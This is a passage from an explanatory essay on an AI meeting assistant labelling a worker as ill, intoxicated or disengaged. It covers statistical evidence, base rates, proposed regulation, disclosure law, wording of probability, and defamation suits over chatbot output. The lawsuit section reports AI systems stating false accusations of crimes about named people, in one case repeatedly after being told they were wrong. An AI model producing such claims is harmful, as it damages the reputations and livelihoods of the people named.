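Lara Buchak defended the first premise in 2014 with the example of a stolen phone. Only Jake or Barbara could have taken it, and the only other thing you know is that men steal phones ten times as often as women. Jake is then about 91 percent likely to have done it, but it would be wrong to blame him. You also cannot give Jake 91 percent of the blame and Barbara 9 percent, because one of them is innocent.

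The second premise owes much to Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1986 discussion of a driver injured by an unidentified taxi. If 60 percent of the taxis in town belong to Red Cab, the company is probably responsible, but a court that held it liable on that basis alone would be right only by luck. An eyewitness who saw a red taxi provides a different kind of evidence, because the color of the taxi helped to cause the testimony, whereas nothing about the accident caused Red Cab to own 60 percent of the taxis.

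Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that morality often requires us to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to the statistics. While that possibility remains open, she says, we don't know that the person did what the statistics suggest. Moss thinks we can also know or fail to know that something is probable, and she applies the same standard to that knowledge. Adding "probably" to an accusation therefore doesn't automatically make it acceptable.

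The best-known reply is that all evidence is probabilistic. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer points out that we trust an eyewitness because eyewitnesses are usually right, which is a statistic about other cases. A breath test also has an error rate. If a court may rely on a witness who is right 80 percent of the time, it seems odd to reject a statistic that is right 90 percent of the time. Thomson can answer that her distinction concerns how the evidence arose, not how certain it is. But she then has to explain why a court should accept more mistakes in order to use evidence with the right origin.

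One explanation, which David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued for in 2012, is that punishing people on the basis of group statistics gives them little reason to behave well, because their own conduct barely affects whether they are punished. If a night-shift worker's label depends mostly on how often other night workers lose interest, the worker gains little by paying attention.

The third premise is only partly true of the assistant's note. Slurred speech and missed questions are facts about this worker, and drinking could have caused them. The strength of this evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often this pattern appears when people have been drinking than when they haven't.

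| State | Probability before the meeting | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1% | 28 | 22% |
| Intoxicated | 0.2% | 40 | 7% |
| Disengaged | 10% | 5 | 37% |

Disengagement has the lowest ratio and ranks first only because of its base rate, which is the kind of reason Thomson and Buchak distrust. But an assistant that ignored base rates would rank intoxication first, even though it is the least probable of the three explanations. Their argument therefore makes more sense as a limit on how the manager may use the probability than as advice on calculating it.

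The manager in the running case can see without the philosophical argument that 37 percent is too low to justify blame. That argument would matter more if a future assistant gave a well-calibrated 95 percent.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

Rima Basu goes further and argues that a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. Her 2019 paper with Mark Schroeder describes someone who has been sober for eight months after years of drinking and resists the wine at a reception. A visiting speaker spills some on this person's sleeve, and at home their spouse smells it and concludes that they have started drinking again. The spouse has good evidence and may say nothing, but the person feels wronged by the belief and seems owed an apology.

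Basu argues that what we think of one another matters to us, as well as how we treat one another, so we owe people some care in what we believe about them. Someone who believes the worst of a person without considering that person's point of view fails in this duty, even if statistics support the belief. If she is right, the assistant's note can lead the manager to wrong the worker simply by believing it.

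Critics reply that beliefs should follow the evidence, and that people can't choose beliefs the way they choose actions. Georgi Gardiner argues that the beliefs in such examples often already fail ordinary standards of evidence, for instance because the believer ignored other explanations. This would apply to a manager who believed "disengaged" at 37 percent. The spouse is a harder case, because wine on the breath or clothes of someone with a history of drinking is real evidence.

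The spouse could also have asked, and probably should have. The critics and Basu can agree on this, because asking gets better evidence and shows respect. Basu's view applies less to illness. A colleague who suspects a stroke thinks nothing bad of the worker's character, and few people would want an apology for the suspicion.

### Seven questions before an inference

Existing laws depend heavily on the type of data or the type of decision. Horiuchi proposes starting instead from a common trigger that applies whether a system used brain signals, a face or a transcript. The trigger is met when technology produces or substantially shapes an output such as a score or label, someone treats the output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, attends or intends, and the output is linked to an identifiable person. Calling the result "engagement" or "risk" doesn't avoid the trigger. It doesn't cover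 a manager's unaided impression or a heart-rate reading that nobody interprets as anxiety.

Horiuchi distinguishes two ways such an output can do harm. An institution may rely on a wrong inference, or it may exploit a correct one, for example by discovering a secret or taking advantage of a weakness. Horiuchi cites a study in which smartphone data helped predict how severe people's depression would become. Making such a system more accurate reduces the first kind of harm but can increase the second, so a developer can't answer an objection about secrecy by pointing to accuracy. Horiuchi therefore assigns one set of duties to validity and uncertainty and another to intrusion and power.

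How strict the duties are then depends on the answers to seven questions, asked in a fixed order. The answers below are for a case in which the employer records every meeting, hasn't told the worker about the notes, and uses them in a disciplinary decision.

| Question | Answer for "disengaged" |
|---|---|
| Does the trigger apply? | Yes, because the label concerns attention |
| Does the system itself intervene on the person without consent? | No, because the manager decides what to do |
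| Is the inference hidden from the person? | Yes |
| Does it affect a major decision, such as one about employment? | Yes |
| Would refusing cost the person something important, with no equivalent alternative? | Probably, if recording is a condition of the job |
| Is there a special risk, such as continuous monitoring or dependence on an institution? | Yes |
| Could an error in an intervention cause serious harm that is hard to reverse? | Possibly |

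Using the note in a major decision puts it in Tier 3, the strictest of three sets of requirements for permitted practices. Tier 1 covers uses such as a private mood diary, and Tier 2 adds safeguards for conditions such as continuous monitoring. In Tier 3, the employer would have to validate the system for this exact use, arrange independent review, let the worker contest the result and, where feasible, offer an equivalent process that doesn't use such inferences. An employer with 300 staff can't run the validation study described earlier, so Tier 3 might amount to a ban for most workplaces.

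Horiuchi also sets out a presumptive prohibition, which only a narrow legal exception could lift. It covers certain automated interventions made without consent. It also covers inferences about a "core attribute", such as mental health or religious commitment, that are hidden or impossible to refuse and that either affect a major decision or serve to manipulate the person. If the note had attributed the disengagement to depression, it would meet these conditions. Disengagement in one meeting probably isn't a core attribute, because the definition excludes momentary reactions.

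The proposal covers mental states, so it doesn't easily extend to physical illness. A note that blamed flu would fall outside it, even if the manager used the note to deny the worker a promotion. Intoxication could be covered because it affects self-control, which the trigger mentions, but an alcohol level alone probably wouldn't be. A single note naming all three causes would be only partly covered, and the employer would still need to look to health-data or disability law for the rest.

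The objection Horiuchi takes most seriously is that the law should regulate harmful actions and leave inferences alone. Horiuchi agrees that a law should define the harmful act directly where it can. But the note may already have reached the personnel department by the time the manager disciplines the worker, and duties that begin when the system produces a label could limit where that label goes. Nobody has tested whether the scheme would do this well. Horiuchi describes the thresholds as provisional legal design, and companies could argue for readings of terms such as "substantial disadvantage" that favor them.

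### The case for inferring danger

Refusing to infer a person's condition can lead to deaths. According to NHTSA, 12,429 people died in the United States in 2023 in crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit, which was 30 percent of all traffic deaths. A technology that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save more than 1,200 lives a year. Many of the people at risk are passengers, pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to ride or share the road with a drunk driver. A drunk driver's interest in privacy is weak compared with the danger to these people.

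Medical emergencies are an equally strong argument against a rule that forbids all inference about health. By one widely cited estimate, a typical large stroke destroys 1.9 million brain cells every minute until doctors restore the blood flow. Suppose the worker lives alone and begins to slur words on a video call, but colleagues assume the line is bad and the call ends. An assistant that compared the worker's speech with earlier calls and raised an alarm might be the only chance of getting help in time. The rule would forbid this, even though the worker would probably have wanted the alarm.

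These cases show that a general ban on inferring people's states would be too broad, and that the harm from silence should count as well as the harm from a false label. They don't justify every system sold as a safety device, since most of the drivers a detector flags could be sober.

### Does acting on danger require naming its cause?

Choosing how to respond to someone's behaviour often doesn't require an explanation of it. The European Commission gives the example of a car that detects when a driver loses focus through drowsiness, sleep or a sudden health problem, and then warns the driver or stops safely. The car can respond in the same way to all three. Similarly, a supervisor who sees someone steer a forklift into a shelf can take the keys without deciding whether the driver is drunk, ill or exhausted. Public campaigns about stroke teach people to call an ambulance if someone's face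 droops, an arm weakens or speech slurs, and callers don't have to be sure that it is a stroke.

The amount of evidence needed depends on what the recipient is going to do. Let p be the probability of the state, B the harm that acting prevents if the state is present, and C the harm that acting causes if it is absent. Acting does more good than harm on average when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose that a phone call to check on the worker would prevent 10 hours of trouble if the worker is intoxicated and waste six minutes (0.1 hours) if not. The call is worthwhile if the probability of intoxication is above 0.1 ÷ 10.1, or about 1 percent, so the 7 percent probability easily justifies it. If a disciplinary hearing would prevent the same 10 hours but take 40 hours from a sober worker, the threshold is 80 percent. Buchak would reject any such threshold for blame, but her objection doesn't apply to the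 call.

Some responses do depend on the cause. A tired driver may be safe after a nap, a drunk one may need to wait until morning, and someone with low blood sugar needs sugar at once. The cause also matters before the car has moved. There is no bad driving to detect yet, so a system meant to keep drunk drivers off the road has to detect the alcohol itself. NHTSA notes that preventing a car from starting is likely to work well, but stopping a moving car in its lane could create new dangers.

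An emergency alert can also name a possibility without presenting it as an explanation. For example, "Slurred speech can be a sign of a stroke; check on them now" gives a colleague a reason to hurry and a condition to rule out, but makes no claim about why the worker missed two questions.

Leaving out the cause is also risky, because a manager who reads only that the worker's speech was unclear may still guess that the worker was drunk. Software can reduce that risk by reporting facts that someone can check, such as a drop in audio quality at 10:14, but it can't stop the manager from guessing.

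## Who should be told, and in what words?

Even when a report only describes a worker's behavior, the employer must decide whom to tell. This involves three separate decisions: whether to tell workers that software infers their states, whether to tell a particular worker what it inferred, and whether to tell anyone else. Many notice laws cover only the first, so an employer can tell everyone about its meeting assistant and still keep what it inferred about each worker secret.

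### Telling people that a system infers their states

A general notice is easy to give and helps people protect themselves. A worker who knows that an assistant will analyze the meeting can keep a recording, or mention at the start that the connection is bad. But people who know that software is judging their attention may stare at the camera instead of taking notes. A notice is also of limited use to someone who can't refuse. The New Jersey plaintiff knew what the webcam software would do, and complained that she couldn't reasonably avoid it. These problems are good reasons to offer an alternative, but they don't justify secrecy, since a worker who doesn't know about the system can't object to it.

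Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organizations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* explain. The amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems did not delay this duty. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, organizations must give notice no later than a person's first exposure, in a form the person can see or hear, such as a pop-up before a game or a sign near a camera. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Giving notice doesn't legalize banned uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work.

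Like the ban, the duty probably doesn't cover illness, intoxication or inferences from written text, so it may well not apply to the worker in the running case. However, Article 50 also covers systems that use biometric data to sort people into categories, such as age groups, and a regulator might argue that sorting voices into "sober" and "drunk" counts. Even where the duty applies, it only requires telling people that the system is operating, not what it concluded about them. The GDPR goes further, because it generally lets people obtain a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them.

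The United States has no general federal rule, but some states require notice. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to notify employees when they use AI in decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. California rules that take effect in January 2027 require advance notice of what the system is for and how it works, and let people ask how it reached a result about them. But these rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so they may not cover a manager who reads the assistant's note, looks into it and then decides.

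None of these rules helps much when a manager types a description of the worker into a general chatbot. The chatbot's developer has no practical way to notify the worker, so only the manager or the employer can do so.

### Telling the worker what the system inferred

The worker needs to see the label to challenge it, preferably the same day, while a breath test and the connection log can still help. Seeing it may also benefit the worker medically, since someone who learns that their speech was unclear in three meetings this month might see a doctor.

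But learning of a label can do harm, even if the label is false. In 2019 Bradley Turnwald, Alia Crum and colleagues told people at random that they had either the favorable or the unfavorable version of a gene related to exercise. Those told they had the unfavorable version had less endurance on a treadmill than before, whichever version they really had. In a 2014 study of healthy older adults, people who knew they carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease did worse on a memory test than carriers who didn't know.

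A 2009 trial of 162 adult children of people with Alzheimer's was more reassuring. Those who learned whether they carried the same variant were no more anxious or depressed over the following year than those who weren't told. But they had volunteered to find out and received counseling, unlike a worker who opens an email saying that software has detected a possible neurological disease.

An employer can reduce this harm by first telling the worker what the assistant observed, then giving the exact label if the worker wants it. Once a manager has read the label, withholding it altogether is much harder to defend, because it can affect the worker's career even if the worker doesn't know about it. If nobody has seen or used the label, deleting it may be kinder than disclosing it.

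### Telling anyone else

Danger is the best reason to tell a third person. A colleague can immediately call an ambulance, or a supervisor can take away the forklift keys, and waiting for the worker's permission could get someone killed.

A manager who wants to know why a meeting went badly has a weaker claim to be told. The manager may need to repeat the two questions or find cover for the worker, and can do either without a medical guess. If a possible illness needs follow-up, an occupational doctor can discuss it with the worker in confidence.

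Every additional recipient also multiplies the effect of a mistake. Suppose the assistant sends a warning about possible intoxication to a manager and two people in personnel after each of the 134 meetings with the pattern. They would receive 402 warnings in total, each of which could lead the recipient to think badly of a worker, and 372 of those warnings would be about someone who was sober. The two people in personnel didn't attend the meetings, so they have nothing to weigh against the warnings.

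### Fixed words for probability

If the employer does report a cause, it has to decide how to express the uncertainty. American intelligence agencies have struggled with this since at least 1951, when an estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. His colleagues had all agreed on the wording, but when he asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent.

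*ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, now requires the agencies' analysts to express likelihood with one of two sets of seven terms. The table lists one set, with the ranges from *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026), and shows how it applies to the running case.

| Term | Range | Running case |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | – |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Intoxicated (7%) |
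| Unlikely | 20–45% | Ill (22%), none of these (33%), disengaged (37%) |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | – |
| Likely | 55–80% | One of the three named states (67%) |
| Very likely | 80–95% | – |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | – |

On this scale, it is likely that the worker was ill, intoxicated or disengaged, but each of these states is unlikely or very unlikely. A manager who read both statements would be much less tempted to pick one cause and act on it. The scale is coarse, though, and uses the same word for 22 and 37 percent.

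The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and anyone can state that with high confidence. The 37 percent for disengagement deserves low confidence, because nobody has tested the assistant on this workforce and it didn't have the connection log. The directive bars analysts from combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, since readers could mistake "high confidence" for "very likely". The 2007 version didn't define confidence levels, and agencies were inconsistent in distinguishing confidence from likelihood, according to the National Intelligence University.

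ODNI also expects analysts to explain why they are uncertain and, where appropriate, what would change that uncertainty. The assistant's note would therefore need to add that the connection log was missing and that its contents could make all three causes less likely.

Readers don't reliably learn a fixed scale. The UN's climate panel uses a similar one, and in a 2014 study David Budescu and colleagues tested its terms on people in 24 countries. Readers tended to take the terms as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their readings closer to the panel's meaning. In experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, giving a numerical range reduced people's trust in a figure only slightly, and less than a vague verbal warning did, which may reassure vendors who worry that admitting uncertainty will lose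 them users' trust. Still, the experiments on uncertain beliefs suggest that a manager could understand "37 percent" correctly and then plan as if disengagement were certain.

### How strongly the evidence favors one explanation

Forensic scientists in many European laboratories are supposed to avoid giving the probability that a suspect did something. Guidelines that the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes published in 2015 tell them instead to report a likelihood ratio that compares two explanations of the findings. The court then combines the ratio with the rest of the evidence:

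odds after the findings = odds before the findings × likelihood ratio

In the running case, the pattern appears in 50 percent of meetings with an intoxicated worker and 30 percent of those with an ill one. The likelihood ratio of intoxication against illness is therefore 50 ÷ 30, or about 1.7. Before the meeting, intoxication was only a fifth as common as illness, so afterwards the odds are

(20 ÷ 100) × (50 ÷ 30) = 1 ÷ 3

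The pattern slightly favors intoxication, yet illness remains three times as probable.

The ratio also depends on which alternative the reporter chooses. The likelihood ratio of 40 given earlier compared intoxicated workers with everyone else.

| Alternative to intoxication | How often it produces the pattern | Likelihood ratio | Wording on the European scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 30% | 1.7 | Too small for "weak support" |
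| Disengaged | 5% | 10 | Between "weak" and "moderate support" |
| Anyone not intoxicated | 1.2% | 40 | "Moderate support" |
| None of the named states | 0.5% | 100 | Between "moderate" and "moderately strong support" |

All four ratios are correct. An employer who wanted to discipline the worker could quote the ratio of 100, and the worker's lawyer could quote the ratio of 1.7. The guidelines address this in criminal cases by having the scientist consider both the prosecution's explanation and the defense's, but nobody gives the assistant the worker's explanation.

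It makes sense for a scientist to leave the final probability to a court, which hears witnesses and other evidence that the scientist shouldn't try to judge. But a manager usually has no idea how often workers are drunk or ill in meetings, so a likelihood ratio without base rates leaves the manager to guess the number that matters most.

People also misread these ratios. A common mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, is to treat the probability of the evidence given an explanation as the probability of the explanation given the evidence. A manager who makes this mistake will conclude that the worker is 1.7 times as likely to have been drunk as ill, when drunkenness is only a third as likely as illness. People can misread verbal versions too. Kristy Martire and colleagues found in 2013 that when an expert described evidence as giving weak support for a defendant's guilt, people tended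 to become less convinced of it, as though the evidence pointed to innocence.

### What accident investigators mean by "probable cause"

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other transport accidents and issues a finding of "probable cause" without attaching a number to "probable". Its confidence comes from months of work on flight recorders, wreckage, medical tests and interviews, and it can reconsider a finding if new evidence appears.

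The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on EgyptAir Flight 990, which crashed into the Atlantic in 1999 with 217 people on board, shows how carefully investigators can limit a causal claim about a person. In 2002 the board attributed the crash to the relief first officer's movements of the controls, but said it had not determined why he made them. Egyptian authorities disputed that attribution and argued for a mechanical failure. The board offered no motive even with cockpit recordings and radar data, whereas the assistant's note offers one after a single meeting.

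The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. If a company copied the NTSB's phrase "probable cause" into its meeting notes, the notes would sound as authoritative as an NTSB finding without the same evidence or legal protection. The phrase also means sufficient grounds for an arrest in American criminal law, so it is a particularly bad heading for a note about possible drinking.

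How a report describes an accident can influence whom readers want to correct. In a 2018 experiment, Derek Heraghty, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae gave people different written accounts of the same accident. People who read an account built around a chain of errors were more inclined to recommend action aimed at individuals than those who read about the wider circumstances. The experiment didn't test how certain readers think a "probable cause" is, which matters for the assistant's note.

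### Four versions of the note

The assistant could report the same meeting in any of the following ways.

| Version | What it reveals | What it hides | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bare label:** "Probable cause: disengagement." | The state the system ranked first | The 63 percent chance that the worker wasn't disengaged, and all the alternatives | The manager treats a guess as a finding |
| **Percentages:** "Disengaged 37%, none of these 33%, ill 22%, intoxicated 7%. Connection log not checked." | Every alternative and the missing evidence | The base rates, and whether the state caused the behavior | The manager acts on the top figure, or remembers only "intoxicated" |
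| **Likelihood ratio:** "This pattern is 1.7 times as probable if the worker was intoxicated as if they were ill." | How far the pattern separates two explanations | That illness is three times as probable, and that there are other explanations | The manager concludes that the worker was probably drunk |
| **Behavior:** "Speech was unclear twice and two questions went unanswered. Please check that they are all right and could hear." | What happened, in terms anyone can verify | Any estimate of the cause | The manager guesses the cause, or does nothing |

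The percentages are the most informative version and would suit a reviewer checking the system. But they are useful only if the system is calibrated, which a small employer can't check. They also reveal a health inference to everyone who reads them. The innuendo experiments suggest that even a correct 7 percent can plant the idea of drinking.

A likelihood ratio could help a doctor who has examined the worker and knows how common each condition is. On its own, it is the most misleading of the four for a manager, because it favors intoxication, the least probable state.

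The behavior version makes the fewest claims that could be wrong, and it leads the manager to ask the person who knows most about what happened. But it isn't neutral. If the worker answered nine other questions clearly, reporting only the two they missed makes the meeting sound worse than it was. The behavior version is also too weak if the worker is about to operate machinery, because the supervisor then needs a clear warning to stop them until someone has checked.

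### When "probably" can still be defamatory

A hedge in the note may not protect its sender from a defamation suit. In the United States, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant, with at least some degree of fault, communicated a false and damaging statement about the plaintiff to a third person. The leading case on opinions is *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). A newspaper columnist had implied that Michael Milkovich, a high-school wrestling coach, lied under oath about a brawl at a match, and the newspaper argued that this was opinion.

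The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Milkovich and rejected a separate exemption for anything labeled opinion. Someone who writes "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that they know facts that justify the conclusion. Even if the writer gives those facts, the statement may imply a falsehood if the facts are wrong or incomplete, or the writer has misjudged them. Opinions that imply nothing provably false remain protected, at least on matters of public concern.

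Justice William Brennan agreed with most of this reasoning but dissented from the result. He thought words such as "probably" and "apparently" showed readers that the columnist was guessing. He also cited an example from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Writing "I think C must be an alcoholic" about a neighbor can be defamatory because it suggests that the writer knows more than they have said. It can't suggest this if the writer explains that they have seen C only twice in six months, each time in a deck chair with a drink.

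The bare label "probably intoxicated" resembles the first statement. It may imply even more, because the manager may assume the software detected something people can't hear. Adding the slurred speech and the missed questions would help, but the supporting facts would be incomplete if the note left out a failing connection. The version that describes behavior is the safest because it draws no damaging conclusion.

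Percentages are harder to classify. "The software estimated a 7 percent probability of intoxication" can be literally true of a sober worker, but a court would also consider what a reasonable manager would take it to imply. The worker could disprove a claim of drunkenness with a breath test, but "disengaged" is much harder to disprove, so defamation law offers less protection against the label the assistant is least able to verify. Many states also protect good-faith messages between people with a shared business interest, which could cover a note to the worker's manager but not one sent around the office.

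### Lawsuits over chatbot statements

The best-known suit against a chatbot's developer failed. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit and got a summary that falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he had conceded that he suffered no actual damage.

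The worker would have a stronger case on some of these points. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the claim was false, but a manager may believe the note and act on it. The worker is also a private person, so under American law they would not normally have to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects that as users come to trust AI more, it will become harder to argue that they don't believe it. Tedone adds that under English law, a person would struggle to show serious harm to their reputation if the only reader recognized the error.

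In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company alleges that customers did believe a false statement in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The alleged statement was that the state attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices. One customer allegedly canceled a $150,000 contract even after the company's chief executive explained that this was untrue. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and to have evidence of financial loss. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it, without addressing whether Google had defamed anyone.

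In July 2026 a Delaware judge also let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit against Google, which he alleges falsely accused him, through its AI, of crimes including sexual assault. In her opinion, on the Delaware Courts website, she distinguished Walters's case because the Georgia court had evidence about what the reader saw and knew. She declined to decide the effect of Google's disclaimers before the parties had exchanged evidence, and noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a recipient believed the statement. The ruling didn't settle whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had accepted that it can for the purposes of its motion only.

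A court in Munich went further in May 2026 and held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google had argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the linked sources. The judges rejected this and found that the overview gave readers no sign it might be unreliable. Google said it would appeal, Richard Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW.

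The alleged falsehoods in these disputes are flat claims about crimes and lawsuits, not hedged explanations of someone's behavior, so it remains uncertain how courts would treat "probably intoxicated". The suits suggest that a warning to the publisher can matter as much as a warning to the reader. Starbuck alleges that he notified Google's lawyers before the statements he is suing over appeared, and the judge accepted this as support for his claim at this early stage. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI kept making false claims about him, including that he was serving a life sentence for murder, long after he told the company they were wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that part of his suit survived a motion to dismiss in September 2026 and that he filed an amended complaint in October. An employer that keeps circulating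 "possible intoxication" after the worker has sent in the connection log would similarly find it harder to call the accusation an honest mistake.
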